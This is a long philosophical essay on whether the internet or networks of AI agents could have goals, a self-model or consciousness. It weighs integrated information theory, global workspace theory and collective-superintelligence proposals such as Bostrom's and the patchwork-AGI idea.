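DeDeo's work suggests a way to test whether the internet pursues goals. We could propose an aim for the whole network, use it to predict how the network will respond to a disturbance, and compare that prediction with one based on the parts. Somebody who knew everything about the parts could always predict at least as well, because agency requires only weak emergence. The prediction based on the parts should therefore use only what an observer could reasonably find out about the companies, states, users and protocols involved. On Wikipedia, knowing a page's mode would help us predict the next edit even if we knew nothing about the editors.

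The activist John Gilmore's well-known 1993 claim that the Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it attributes a goal to the whole network. If the network had that goal, we would expect it to resist wherever a government tried to cut it off. People often get around censorship with copied pages and encrypted connections, but China has filtered foreign websites for decades, and Egypt's network companies disconnected the country in 2011 when the government told them to. We can better predict these cases from who controls the cables and how much users want the blocked material. Routing software detects broken connections, but it can't distinguish censorship from other reasons a page is missing.

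Staying connected is a more plausible aim, since data is usually rerouted around a broken cable. But the routing rules are enough to explain this, and the interests of the companies that run the networks explain the exceptions. In October 2005, Level 3 ended its direct connection with Cogent, a rival network company, in a commercial dispute, and some customers of one company could not reach customers of the other. If the Internet aimed to stay connected, we would expect it to have found a new route, but the dispute explains why there wasn't one.

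A defender could propose a subtler aim, and a test might one day support it, but the aim would have to be specific enough that evidence could count against it. "The internet wants to grow" fits nearly everything that has happened so far, but so does the explanation that companies make money by selling connections.

### Candidates for a self-model

An agent that regulates itself also needs a model of itself. The model need not be detailed, but it has to cover the whole system, distinguish the system from its surroundings, change when the system changes, and guide what the system does. Several things in the network meet some of these requirements.

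Routing tables guide the network most directly. Routers use these lists to match a block of addresses to the next stop on the route. A router on a major line may hold around a million entries, and it updates them when neighbouring networks announce a change. But each table covers only the routes from one place, and no table combines them all. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan and accidentally announced to other networks that it was the way to reach some of YouTube's addresses. For about two hours, much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan. The routers had no model of the whole network to check the announcement against, so engineers had to correct the error. Many networks now compare such announcements with signed records, but these show only which networks may announce an address, not how well the whole network is working.

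A search index covers far more of what the web contains, including many pages about the internet. It also influences what it describes, because website owners change their pages to rank higher. But it omits the machines and cables that deliver those pages, as well as most private messages. Its owner uses it to answer searches, and nothing in it would lead the network to repair itself if half the web slowed down.

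Traffic measurement comes closer to describing the network's condition. Researchers such as those at CAIDA record how busy particular lines are, and companies monitor their own equipment. The researchers' measurements go to people who may write a paper about them, so they seldom guide the network directly. A company's measurements can guide its own network directly. In 2013 Google described central programs that collect information about the links between its data centres and the demand for capacity, then decide how much traffic each route should carry. This is a simple self-model, but it represents and regulates only Google's private network.

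People who argue about the internet think about it as a whole. In a 2021 paper, excerpted at length in P2P Foundation's *Noospheric Consciousness*, Shima Beigi and Francis Heylighen treat this kind of debate as a step towards self-awareness. They compare stored pages and automatic message delivery to the subconscious, and ideas that people are discussing to conscious thought, which they connect with global workspace theory. Their example of emerging "meta-awareness" is the discussion of how to redesign social media to spread less false news and create fewer echo chambers.

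Public debate about the internet is the best candidate for the network's model of itself, because its conclusions can change the network. But participants disagree about how the network works. Some blame false news on the ranking software, others on advertisers or readers, and nothing combines these accounts into one that the network could act on. When something does change, usually a company or a parliament has chosen one account and acted on it in the part of the network it has authority over. The network may therefore have no model of itself, even though the people debating it each have one.

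### The immature technosphere

A system that depends on its surroundings needs to regulate them as well as itself. In *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022) ask whether a whole planet could do this. They define planetary intelligence as collective knowledge operating on a planetary scale and becoming part of how the planet's systems work. Their technosphere covers much more than the internet. It is the combined activity of technology across the planet, including transport, industry and government offices.

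They suggest five properties to look for. The intelligence should emerge from the planet's life as a whole, and information should flow through the planet's networks. The information should also have meaning for the system, as a trail of sugar does for a bacterium that swims along it to feed. The parts should adapt to one another and to the patterns they jointly create. Finally, the system should be autopoietic, producing and maintaining what it needs to continue. Frank and colleagues use these properties to distinguish four stages:

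- **Immature biosphere:** life exists but has little effect on the planet as a whole, as on the early Earth.
- **Mature biosphere:** life strongly shapes the air, oceans and land. On Earth, bacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which led to the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light.
- **Immature technosphere:** industry changes the planet without intending to.
- **Mature technosphere:** a civilisation deliberately adjusts its activities to keep both itself and the biosphere going.

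Frank and colleagues judge today's technosphere immature and rate it below a mature biosphere in planetary intelligence. It has worldwide networks and plenty of meaningful information, but it damages the climate and other conditions it depends on. Heylighen's superorganism is also autopoietic, or self-producing, but Frank and colleagues ask whether society can keep producing what it needs.

They express the danger as a ratio, taken from an earlier model by Savitch and colleagues:

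γ = (S × P × N) / (B × ΔT)

S is how much the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles, P is the carbon dioxide each person produces, and N is the largest population the planet can support. B is the birth rate without technology, and ΔT is the temperature change the civilisation can tolerate. When γ is above 1, the civilisation changes the climate faster than the planet's own processes do. Halving the carbon dioxide per person would halve γ. In one run starting from the Earth of 1850, the crisis begins around 2800 and halves the population within three centuries. This is much later than the warming we already observe, which shows that the model is only an illustration.

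The verdict that the technosphere undermines itself counts against the idea that the whole already regulates itself well, which early writers such as Russell hoped a global brain would do. It does not show that the technosphere has no mind, since a heavy smoker undermines his own health and still has beliefs and aims. The stages are also speculative. The University of Rochester, where Frank works, reports that the three call their paper a "thought experiment", and their chart of how the five properties grow is only schematic. A response in the journal *Inference* places the paper among narratives that give humanity a leading role. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that their idea is partly something to aspire to.

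### Ozone and climate

Frank and colleagues cite the rescue of the ozone layer as an early example of planetary intelligence, and a response to global warming as one still in progress. They call both "nascent" because individuals and governments made the decisions. They say that a benevolent dictator would not count and that no central authority is necessary. But any treaty would still consist of government decisions, so it is hard to see what would fully meet their standard.

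The two cases are more useful when compared. By the mid-1980s, scientists had strong evidence that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying ozone. In 1987, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to limit them. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, CFC production has almost stopped, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The treaty gives its members something like the procedure List and Pettit describe. Expert panels report at least every four years, and members can tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote that also binds those who voted against it.

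Governments also get regular scientific reports about the climate. But they negotiate mainly by consensus, and under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each country sets its own target. The world now emits far more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did in 1992, when governments adopted the UN climate convention. In both cases people had a good picture of what was happening to the planet, and with ozone they used it to make binding decisions.

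The industries differed as well as the voting rules. A small number of companies made most CFCs and could develop substitutes, while fossil fuels powered most of the world economy. Still, the comparison counts against the idea that connecting people is enough to make the planet act intelligently, because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol before the web existed, and nearly all the climate negotiations have taken place since.

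### Who would be responsible

Whether a group is an agent affects whom we can blame. List and Pettit hold that a group can be responsible in its own right if it faces a morally important choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. Suppose the three engineers decide by the premises, retire the old protocol, and cause equipment in a hospital to fail. If we could blame only individuals, each would have a good excuse, since Ben and Carla opposed the decision and Maya had only one vote in three. We can also blame the committee, because its procedure produced the decision and it could have adopted a different one.

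This doesn't excuse the members, who accepted the procedure and knew they might have to act on its results. Since Pettit allows that members may take part unwillingly, we might blame an engineer less if she would have lost her livelihood by refusing.

The internet does not meet these conditions. It has no procedure for weighing a choice, and most of its users are not acting on its behalf. When people blame "the internet" for a harassment campaign, they may be right that no one person did all of it, but blaming the internet doesn't require anyone to change anything. The harassers can answer for their messages, the platform for how its ranking software spread them, and the legislature for the rules it set.

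Pettit also expects a group agent to be able to make and honour commitments. After its outage in November 2025, Cloudflare could say what it would change and its customers could check whether it did, but nobody has the authority to make such a promise for the internet.

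## What theories of consciousness say about the internet

The internet might feel something even if it has no aims of its own. *A landscape of consciousness* (Kuhn, 2024) surveys the many theories this idea could be tested against, from those on which consciousness is physical to those on which it is not. Integrated information theory and global workspace theory matter most here because writers on group minds have applied both to groups or networks, with opposite results.

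### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, starts with experience and asks what sort of physical system could have it. Most scientific theories of consciousness start with the brain and ask how it could produce experience. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, list five features that they think every experience has: it exists for whoever has it, has a structure, is specific, is unified, and has definite borders. They then turn each feature into a requirement that a physical system must meet to have experience.

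Experience is unified, in the sense that someone who reads "HONEYMOON" in the middle of a blank page has one experience of the word, not one of "HONEY" and another of "MOON". Tononi and Koch infer that dividing a conscious system must change how its parts affect one another. In this version of the theory, phi measures how much the least damaging division would change those effects. According to IIT, a system's phi is the amount of experience it has, and what the experience is like depends on the pattern of causes and effects inside the system.

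IIT turns the requirement of definite borders into the exclusion postulate, which says that when several sets of elements overlap, only the set with the highest phi is conscious. Tononi and Koch illustrate this with five small groups of elements that each have a phi of 0.19. The groups also affect one another, so together they form a larger system, but its phi is only 0.03. IIT therefore implies that each small group has its own experience and the larger system has none. Tononi and Koch defend the postulate on grounds of economy, arguing that if an element's influence already counts towards one experience, counting it towards another would count the same difference twice.

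Two people in conversation are a similar case. They affect each other, so the pair has a phi above zero, but each brain has a far higher phi. Each person is therefore conscious, but the pair is not. Tononi and Koch say the same of the United States, which Schwitzgebel thought was probably conscious.

If IIT is right, people and the network do not form one conscious system. If together they had a higher phi than any user's brain, the whole would be conscious, and the users, as parts of it, would have no experiences of their own. Koch's *Is Consciousness Everywhere?* compares this to the Borg of *Star Trek*, who lose their individual minds to a hive mind. But you are having an experience as you read this sentence, and it does not include what several billion other users can see, so your brain isn't part of such a whole. Every other user can reason the same way. Treating whole people as the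 elements instead of their neurons doesn't change the conclusion, because the exclusion postulate also allows only one scale.

IIT also implies that such a mind would arise suddenly. The two halves of the brain communicate through about 200 million fibres. If those fibres slowly became less effective, Tononi and Koch expect that a single experience would at some point suddenly become two. Koch thinks separate minds could also fuse, losing their previous identities. If so, people's experiences would stay separate as the connections between them improved, until the phi of the whole network exceeded that of the brains in it. Their separate experiences would then end. Screens and keyboards, which let a person send a few characters a second, connect brains far too weakly for that.

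### What IIT implies about the machines

The exclusion postulate does not rule out a mind made only of computers and cables, because no user's brain would be part of it. However, Tononi and Koch suspect that a computer would break up into many tiny systems, each with a very low phi, because each transistor exchanges signals with only a few others. Software would make no difference, since according to IIT, simulating a brain does not produce experiences, just as simulating a rainstorm, in Koch's example, does not make anything wet.

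A purely feed-forward network has no phi because signals pass from one layer to the next and never return, so no part both affects the rest and responds to it. Tononi and Koch point out that such a network could in principle give the same answers as a brain, within a time limit, without feeling anything.

Koch told Slate in 2012 that it might already feel like something to be the internet. Three years later, he and Tononi wrote that digital computers would experience "next to nothing". They did not discuss the internet, but a computer exchanges far more signals inside its own chips than over the network, so we should expect phi to peak within the chips. Koch allows that machines wired like brains could have a great deal of integrated information. The exclusion postulate would apply again to a network of such machines. Each machine would have its own experience, and the network would have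 none, unless the links between machines came to rival the connections inside them.

All this is an estimate, and "suspect" is Tononi and Koch's own word.

### How much is left without exclusion

Many critics reject the exclusion postulate. *The Problem with Phi*, by the psychiatrist Michael Cerullo (2015), repeats an objection of Schwitzgebel's. If a tiny organism became part of your brain and the combination had a higher phi than the brain alone, you would immediately lose your consciousness to the combination, even if your behaviour didn't change. The philosopher Max Kramer, in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, accepts that every experience has definite borders but denies that this supports the postulate, since several people can watch the same scene and each have a definite experience of it. He seems right, because the definite borders of an experience show that it contains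 some things and not others, but not that a neuron can contribute to only one experience.

Without the postulate, the users could keep their experiences and the network might have some too. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List 2018) argues that groups would still have very little conscious experience. It uses a simplified version of phi. To calculate it, we divide a system into two parts, fix the state of one, set the other at random, and see how uncertain this makes the next state of the first part. Then we swap the parts and repeat. Phi is low if, for some division, neither part has much effect on the other.

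List expects this of companies and states because their departments depend more on their own staff than on one another, and because most of the thinking happens inside individual heads. He adds that even a board of directors would keep working fairly well if part of it behaved at random. Kramer imagines nine directors, including a machine that votes at random. Under majority rule, the machine decides the outcome only when the other eight split evenly. Even if those eight also voted at random, this would happen only about 27 per cent of the time (70 cases out of 256), and real directors agree more often than random voters would.

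The internet seems to meet these standards less well than a company does. It has no board, and two strangers' video calls are less connected than the sales and accounts departments of one firm. So if companies have almost no conscious experience, the internet as a whole should have even less. But List's reasons are rules of thumb, and Kramer argues that some groups could in principle be integrated enough to be conscious. Schwitzgebel has used IIT to support the opposite conclusion about the United States. List replies that Schwitzgebel uses "integration" in a looser sense, and that a country can be highly integrated in that sense and still have low phi.

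### The web as a global workspace

Bernard Baars, an American psychologist, proposed global workspace theory in 1988. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised unconscious processes that run in parallel, such as those for recognising faces or keeping balance. They share a workspace that can hold very little information at a time. Information competes to enter the workspace and becomes conscious when it is broadcast from there to all the other processes, which can then use it.

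Tononi and Koch describe an experiment that illustrates the competition. Researchers show a red pattern to one eye and a green pattern to the other. People see the two alternate every few seconds, rather than both together, although the patterns never change.

The theory doesn't require the processes to be made of neurons. In a 2021 paper excerpted by the P2P Foundation, Beigi and Heylighen treat the noosphere as the workspace of the global brain. Ideas from specialised sources meet on the web, especially social media, where people pass them on and dispute them. An idea that people repeat and develop often enough reaches "ignition", meaning that it circulates around the world for a while. Once the discussion settles, the result goes into long-term memory, for example as a Wikipedia page, and drops into the background.

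Beigi and Heylighen conclude that the global brain was consciously attending to COVID-19 when they wrote, but not to tuberculosis. Anyone could look up how to treat tuberculosis, but society at large was not questioning what it knew about the disease. Their companion paper, *Collective Consciousness Supported by the Web* (2021), defines the noosphere as "the conscious level of the web".

The comparison only partly meets the theory's requirement of a limited stage. People have a fixed number of hours in a day, and in 2020 the pandemic pushed other subjects out of the news. But this limit applies to each person separately, and billions of people can attend to many things at once. Tuberculosis killed about 1.5 million people that year, and doctors, patients and researchers kept discussing it online. Beigi and Heylighen could fairly reply that these specialists were like one of the brain's unconscious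 processes, because their discussion did not reach everyone else.

Competition is a bigger problem. In the experiment with the two patterns, seeing red stops people from seeing green. On the web, the beliefs that the vaccines were safe and that they were part of a plot both spread widely at the same time, among different people. Beigi and Heylighen acknowledge that closed groups filter out whatever contradicts their story, which keeps information from being integrated globally, and the companion paper calls this form of collective consciousness toxic. But if incompatible ideas can each keep an audience for years, the web seems to contain several workspaces rather than a single one that works badly.

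COVID-19 best fits the requirement for broadcast. Within a few months, hospitals, airlines, schools and parliaments in most of the world had changed what they did because of it. Television, newspapers and government orders contributed to this, as did the web. Hundreds of millions of people watched the moon landing on television in July 1969, three months before anyone sent a message over the network that grew into the internet. If wide circulation is enough to make something a conscious content, then the world already had conscious contents before the internet existed.

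A single platform is a better candidate for a global workspace than the whole internet. Topics compete for the few places on a trending list, and a large audience sees the winners and responds. P2P Foundation's *Human Energy Research Project on the Global Brain and the Noosphere* describes a plan to look for the workspace's equivalent in the noosphere, and such lists would be a sensible place to start. Global workspace theory has no exclusion postulate, so the users of a platform with a true workspace could still have their own experiences.

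Even a perfect match might show only that information was available throughout the system. List repeats the philosopher David Chalmers's objection that the theory doesn't explain why information in a workspace should feel like anything. List therefore accepts that a group can be aware of a fact, as the FBI can be aware of a piece of evidence, but doubts that groups have experiences. Beigi and Heylighen's proposal may be right about this kind of awareness even if it is wrong about experience.

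They also claim support from theories of information integration, arguing that circulating ideas form a coherent pattern. IIT doesn't support this argument. It rules out a collective experience, and it locates information in how elements constrain one another's possible states, not in the messages they send. Tononi and Koch even expect silent neurons to contribute to experience, as long as they are able to fire.

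### Other theories

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory starts from the fact that a brain has to control its own attention. Graziano suggests that it does so with a simplified model of what attention is and where it is directed. The model leaves out the neurons, so people who rely on it describe their attention as an immaterial awareness inside them. To be conscious under this theory, the internet would need its own attention and a model of that attention that helped control it.

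Recommendation systems come surprisingly close to having an attention schema, which is a system's model of its own attention. A video platform predicts what each viewer will attend to next and uses the prediction to steer that viewer. But it models its viewers' attention rather than its own, and it does not share the model with rival platforms. Nothing in the network models the attention of the network as a whole.

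According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when its owner represents herself as being in it. A pain is conscious because I am aware that I am in pain. List sees no reason why a group could not organise itself in this way. A company might hold a view about its market and also keep track of holding it. The internet has no procedure for forming a view of its own, so a higher-order state would have nothing to be about. Animals are also a problem for these theories, because few seem able to think about their own mental states, yet most people believe that dogs feel pain.

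Biological theories tie consciousness to living brains or to something that only living tissue does. They immediately rule out the internet's hardware, but List complains that they do so without much explanation. One version, which Koch once defended with Francis Crick, linked consciousness to neurons firing together about 40 times a second, or once every 25 milliseconds. Light takes roughly 100 milliseconds to travel halfway round the world through glass fibre, so distant machines could not adjust to one another within a cycle. Accurate clocks could keep the machines in step, but this would not require them to interact. Crick and Koch later gave up the idea that this rhythm is sufficient for consciousness, and Tononi and Koch note that neurons also fire in intense synchrony during some seizures, when consciousness disappears.

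A system that includes people contains living brains, but a biological theorist would still want to know why the experience should belong to the whole system and not just to the brains. Heylighen's view of society as a self-producing superorganism gives a possible answer, though a theorist who thinks neurons matter for their chemistry has no reason to accept it.

### The conscious grid

These verdicts are only as reliable as the theories behind them, and IIT has especially determined critics. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, a 2014 exchange with Tononi, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a square grid of XOR gates, simple components that switch on when exactly one of their two inputs is on. A grid of n gates has a phi of about √n, so a million gates would have a phi of about 1,000, and a large enough grid would have a higher phi than a human brain. A single row of gates, however long,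 has a tiny phi. Aaronson thinks it absurd that a grid that does nothing intelligent could be more conscious than a person.

Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious. He replied that science often overturns common sense, as it did when people learned that the Earth goes round the Sun. He also argued that when we look at a blank wall, we see a rich arrangement of places that are near or far, left or right, above or below, and that something with a grid's structure must underlie this experience.

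Aaronson compares IIT to a thermometer that reads lower in boiling water than in ice. We would replace it, because boiling water is one of the cases that taught us what "hot" means. He thinks that before we can trust a theory of consciousness on harder cases, such as fish or coma patients, it has to imply that people are conscious and that walls and simple circuits are not. Our experience of seeing a blank wall does not show that the wall is conscious. Looking at a rope also gives us a structured experience, yet IIT implies that a row of gates is not conscious.

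Tononi cites the cerebellum as evidence for IIT because it has more neurons than the cortex but little integration, and seems to have no experience. Aaronson replies that if we can't trust common sense about the grid, we can't trust it about the cerebellum either. I find this the more damaging objection because it challenges the evidence for the theory as well as one of its strange consequences.

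Still, the grid shows at most that a high phi is not enough for consciousness. The case against a conscious internet rests only on the claim that a high phi is necessary, and List makes the same point about groups. Someone could therefore agree with Aaronson about the grid and still conclude that the internet, with its many separable parts, is not conscious.

### Objections to phi as a requirement

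In one of his main arguments, Cerullo goes further and argues against that claim. He adapts a thought experiment by Chalmers in which tiny robots replace a woman's neurons one at a time. Each robot does exactly what the neuron did, but it gets its instructions by radio from a feed-forward program on an ordinary computer. She keeps talking and acting as before. According to IIT, the system ends with a phi of zero, so her experience must either vanish when one particular neuron is replaced or fade while she keeps saying it is vivid. Cerullo finds both implausible. If he is right, a system can have experiences without a high phi, and IIT's argument against a conscious internet fails.

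Tononi and Koch can reply that they already accept sudden changes, since they predict one when the connection between the brain's halves weakens. They also accept that a machine could behave like a person and feel nothing. Their position is therefore consistent, but people who believe organisation is what matters will find it no easier to accept.

Cerullo also invents a rival theory to test how much the evidence favours IIT. In his Circular Coordinated Message Theory, consciousness depends on how much information travels in loops. Its measure, omicron, is the circulation in the whole system minus the circulation in its parts. The brain's halves each contain many loops, so the theory predicts two minds after surgeons separate them. The cerebellum has few loops, so the theory predicts no experience there. Cerullo doesn't believe this theory, but uses it to show that a trivial alternative fits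 the same facts. The two theories might give different answers about the internet, where replies, and replies to replies, constantly form loops. If so, we could not use the brain data to choose between those answers, because the data fit both theories.

Cerullo's last complaint is that if a light sensor has a little phi, phi cannot measure experience as psychologists and doctors understand it, which goes with memory, attention and the control of behaviour. He calls what IIT describes "protoconsciousness". If he is right, even a high phi for the internet would not mean that it had become conscious in any sense its early enthusiasts had in mind.

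### A direct test of two theories

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories that worked with supporters of both IIT and global workspace theory, published a test of the two theories in *Nature*. Both sides agreed in advance what each theory predicted. The researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

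IIT predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a picture remained in view. They stayed active, but the researchers did not find lasting synchrony. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the front of the brain when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared. The second burst was mostly missing, and the frontal areas carried little information about some features of the pictures that people could plainly see.

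Each theory also got some predictions right, and supporters can blame the failures on the details rather than the central idea. But the experiment did not test the exclusion postulate or what either theory implies about computers. Tononi and Koch say we should first test a theory on people who can tell us what they experience, then extend it to monkeys and unresponsive patients, and only then to machines. Neither theory has securely passed the first stage, so we should treat its implications for the internet as tentative.

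### What would follow morally

List thinks that a being matters for its own sake only if it can have experiences. We can give a company rights, such as the right to make contracts, but only where this serves people. He uses this to explain why a company has a weaker claim to free speech than a person, although both are agents. If the internet feels nothing, it doesn't matter for its own sake either, and cutting off a country's access is wrong because of what it does to the people there, not because it harms the network.

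Even if the network had experiences, they might not be good or bad for it, so it might have no interests. A system that registered only the difference between "this" and "not this", as IIT suggests for a light sensor, would have nothing we could recognise as suffering. If the network could suffer, engineers would have to consider its welfare before shutting down part of it. We would have no obvious way to find out what it wanted, however, because its users' complaints would be about their own lives rather than the network's experiences.

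Knowing that a system had a high phi would do little to help us decide how to treat it. Cerullo gives the example of the nerves around the gut. Even if they had a high phi, few people would say that a surgeon should refuse to cut the vagus nerve, which connects them to the brain, when the operation would save the patient's life, because we have no idea what a high phi in the gut would mean for anybody's welfare. An engineer who learned that a cluster of routers had a high phi would have no idea what that meant for anybody's welfare either.

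According to IIT, a planetary mind made of people and machines would also be a moral disaster for the people, because it could exist only if they stopped having experiences of their own. IIT is therefore incompatible with Teilhard's hope for a shared consciousness. Under global workspace theory, however, the users and the network could both have experiences.

Having experiences would not make the network responsible for what it did. Infants and mice feel pain, but we don't hold them responsible for their actions. Some philosophers think responsibility requires experience, and Kramer notes that on their view a company that feels nothing cannot be fully accountable.

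### Could we test a network as doctors test a brain?

IIT inspired a test that doctors can use with patients who cannot speak. They hold a magnetic coil against the head and send a pulse through the skull to briefly stimulate part of the cortex, while electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response. In a conscious person, the activity spreads to many areas, which respond in different ways at different times. In deep sleep or under a general anaesthetic, it either stays near the coil or spreads as a uniform wave.

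The researchers summarise the response in a single number, the perturbational complexity index, which depends on how far a computer can compress the recording. Suppose we record whether each of eight areas is active (1) or not (0) at three successive moments:

| Response | First moment | Second moment | Third moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 10000000 | 10000000 | 10000000 |
| Uniform | 11111111 | 00000000 | 11111111 |
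| Complex | 10110100 | 01001110 | 11010001 |

We can describe the local and uniform responses in a few words, so they compress well and score low. The complex response has no obvious shorter description, so it scores high. When Tononi and Koch wrote, the index had been high in every conscious person tested and clearly lower whenever people lost consciousness.

On a network, researchers could take a server offline instead of using the magnetic pulse. They would average the other machines' responses over many trials, to separate them from ordinary variations in traffic, and then compress the result.

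The score would be low if the disturbance reached only a few neighbouring machines, or if every machine paused and resumed together. Either result would be further evidence that the network does not work as one system. A high score would be much harder to interpret, because many systems share out work among servers by a rule that imitates chance. One failure could therefore produce an irregular pattern across thousands of machines without any of them combining information.

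The test works on patients because researchers first used it on people who could say whether they had been conscious. They learned which scores accompany experience in a human brain, and that result holds whether or not IIT is true. We can't get such reports from the internet, so we couldn't tell which score, if any, meant that a network was feeling something.

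## What the question means for collective paths to superintelligence

A network that felt nothing could still solve problems far beyond the ability of any person or organisation. Philosophers and computer scientists call intelligence on that scale superintelligence, and some have suggested that it could come from a network rather than a single machine.

### Vinge's awakening and Bostrom's definition

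The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge listed several routes to superhuman intelligence in his 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity". Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, biologists might improve the brain, or people might become so closely linked to computers that they would count as superhuman. Vinge also suggested that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.

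Vinge's forecast requires only that a network be highly intelligent, though talk of it waking up also suggests a single, conscious entity. He expected progress to accelerate sharply once something cleverer than people could design its own successors, and a large research network could do that without being one mind or feeling anything. His evidence also concerned performance, since he thought the computer systems of 1993 would have collapsed under their own complexity if the people who maintained them hadn't been able to help one another on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups.

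In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. The definition does not mention shared goals or experience, and Bostrom allows the smaller intellects to be loosely connected. He imagines MegaEarth, a planet with a million times our population, which was about 7 billion when he wrote. If one person in ten billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, the number of such geniuses alive on MegaEarth is:

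7 × 10^9 × 10^6 / 10^10 = 700,000

Bostrom counts the civilisation of his hypothetical MegaEarth as a collective superintelligence, although its people could be as separate from one another as we are. He also points out that today's humanity comes close to superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, when people lived in small bands. Few people think that humanity has become a single conscious mind since then.

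Collectives do best, in Bostrom's view, on problems that people can divide into parts, work on at the same time and check separately. The work they can't divide sets a limit, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If n workers can share a proportion p of a project equally, and one worker has to do the rest, the group finishes faster than a single worker by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

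If workers can divide 90 per cent of a project among themselves, a thousand of them finish about 9.9 times as fast as one, and a million finish just under 10 times as fast. If they can divide 99 per cent, a thousand workers are about 91 times as fast. Adding people or machines to a network therefore helps much more when nearly all of the work can be divided, whether or not the network is a mind.

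Bostrom thought that improving human networks through better communication and better-run organisations might eventually produce a weak form of superintelligence on its own, but would more probably just make humanity somewhat better at solving problems.

Bostrom also considers whether the internet could come to host a single unified intellect. Machine intelligence is hard enough to build on purpose, so it would be incredible if it appeared by accident. He finds it more plausible that many people would spend years improving search, data formats, software agents and the rules for how those agents interact, until one last addition turned the result into a superintelligence. Deliberate engineering would avoid Carroll's objection about natural selection. But as Bostrom says, this scenario then merges with the ordinary project of building artificial intelligence, and little remains of Vinge's suggestion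 except that the new intellect would run on the internet.

### General AI as a society of agents

Developers have since built many of the software agents that Bostrom had in mind. An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it take actions, such as using a web browser, as well as answer questions. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can. The essay appeared on the website of the DeepMind Institute, a platform that Google launched in September 2026. According to Infobae's *Google lanza el Instituto DeepMind para debatir sobre el futuro* (2026), the institute's essays express their authors' opinions, not Google's official position.

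Bratton and his colleagues write that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", because it assembles models, memories and tools to suit the task (quoted in Neely, 2026, *Agent networks*). They say that a network's intelligence lies in the rules and feedback that connect these parts, and that a well-organised group of models can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter. Heylighen and Beigi made a similar point about their imaginary office.

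The essay also compares societies of agents to earlier transitions in the history of life, from the first many-celled organisms to human culture. Many-celled life produced single organisms, whose cells nearly all carry the same genes and seldom gain by competing with one another. Culture, by contrast, made people far more capable as a group but left them as separate individuals with conflicting interests. A society of agents could follow either example and still be highly intelligent.

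*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls the same possibility "patchwork AGI" and describes how it could work. Suppose a client wants a report on a company's finances. One agent takes the request and asks a second to search for news and official filings. A third extracts revenue and income figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse trends. The coordinating agent then combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone.

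Tomašev and colleagues expect costs to push AI in this direction. The most powerful models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will use cheap specialists wherever these are good enough. Shared protocols let agents find one another and exchange requests. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains expensive, but if it costs almost nothing, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

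One of their premises has weakened. They wrote that no single model came close to the full range of human abilities, and that most models could not handle software tasks that take a person three hours. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeds at least half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours. As single models improve, fewer tasks will need a group. The argument from cost still holds, because a cheap specialist can be the better choice for a simple job.

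Tomašev and colleagues leave open what kind of system the agents would form. Some agents might combine into group agents with aims of their own, as people do in companies. Others might only trade with one another in a market that nobody directs. In that case, the researchers call AGI a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. People could also take part. If the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the system as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

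Tomašev and colleagues would recognise patchwork AGI when a network of agents routinely solved problems that no member could solve alone, across enough different kinds of thinking to count as general. A large company with human staff would already pass this test, so passing it would show that a group was capable but not that it was a single agent. They also propose looking for stable, heavily used clusters of agents, which they call "intelligence cores". This comes closer to a test of unity, although a busy cluster of payment services might look the same on a map of connections.

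The DeepMind researchers accept that there is no convincing evidence yet of a collective with the breadth and adaptability of general intelligence, according to *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта*, a December 2026 report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. They also accept that AGI may arrive as a single model.

### People as parts of a larger AI

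People in a society of agents are mostly customers, supervisors or occasional helpers. In Schneider's Global Brain Argument, they become components of an AI. The argument has four premises:

1. AI keeps improving until at least one system is "hyperintelligent".
2. At least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain, with an integrated presence across the internet that includes, or cooperates with, the leading apps and search engines.
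3. People become "d-nodes" (dynamical nodes) of this system, which means that they both send it information and receive feedback from it.
4. If the first three premises are true, these people are part of a global brain.

Schneider uses "hyperintelligent" to mean either superintelligent or much better than people at some things while worse at others. Language models already fit the second description, so the first premise is true by definition. She also thinks the third premise is true, because social media platforms learn from what users look at and adjust what they show in response. A camera that only sends pictures of a beach would not be a d-node. She is less sure of the second premise, but when she finished the paper in January 2025, she expected it to become true within five to ten years if it wasn't already.

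The fourth premise deserves more doubt than Schneider gives it. A supermarket with a loyalty card learns from what shoppers buy and sends them coupons that affect what they buy next. Information flows both ways, yet we would call the shoppers customers of the supermarket, not parts of it. Schneider expects wearable devices and perhaps brain implants to connect people more closely, and at some point it may become natural to call them parts. But then she needs to specify how close the connection has to be.

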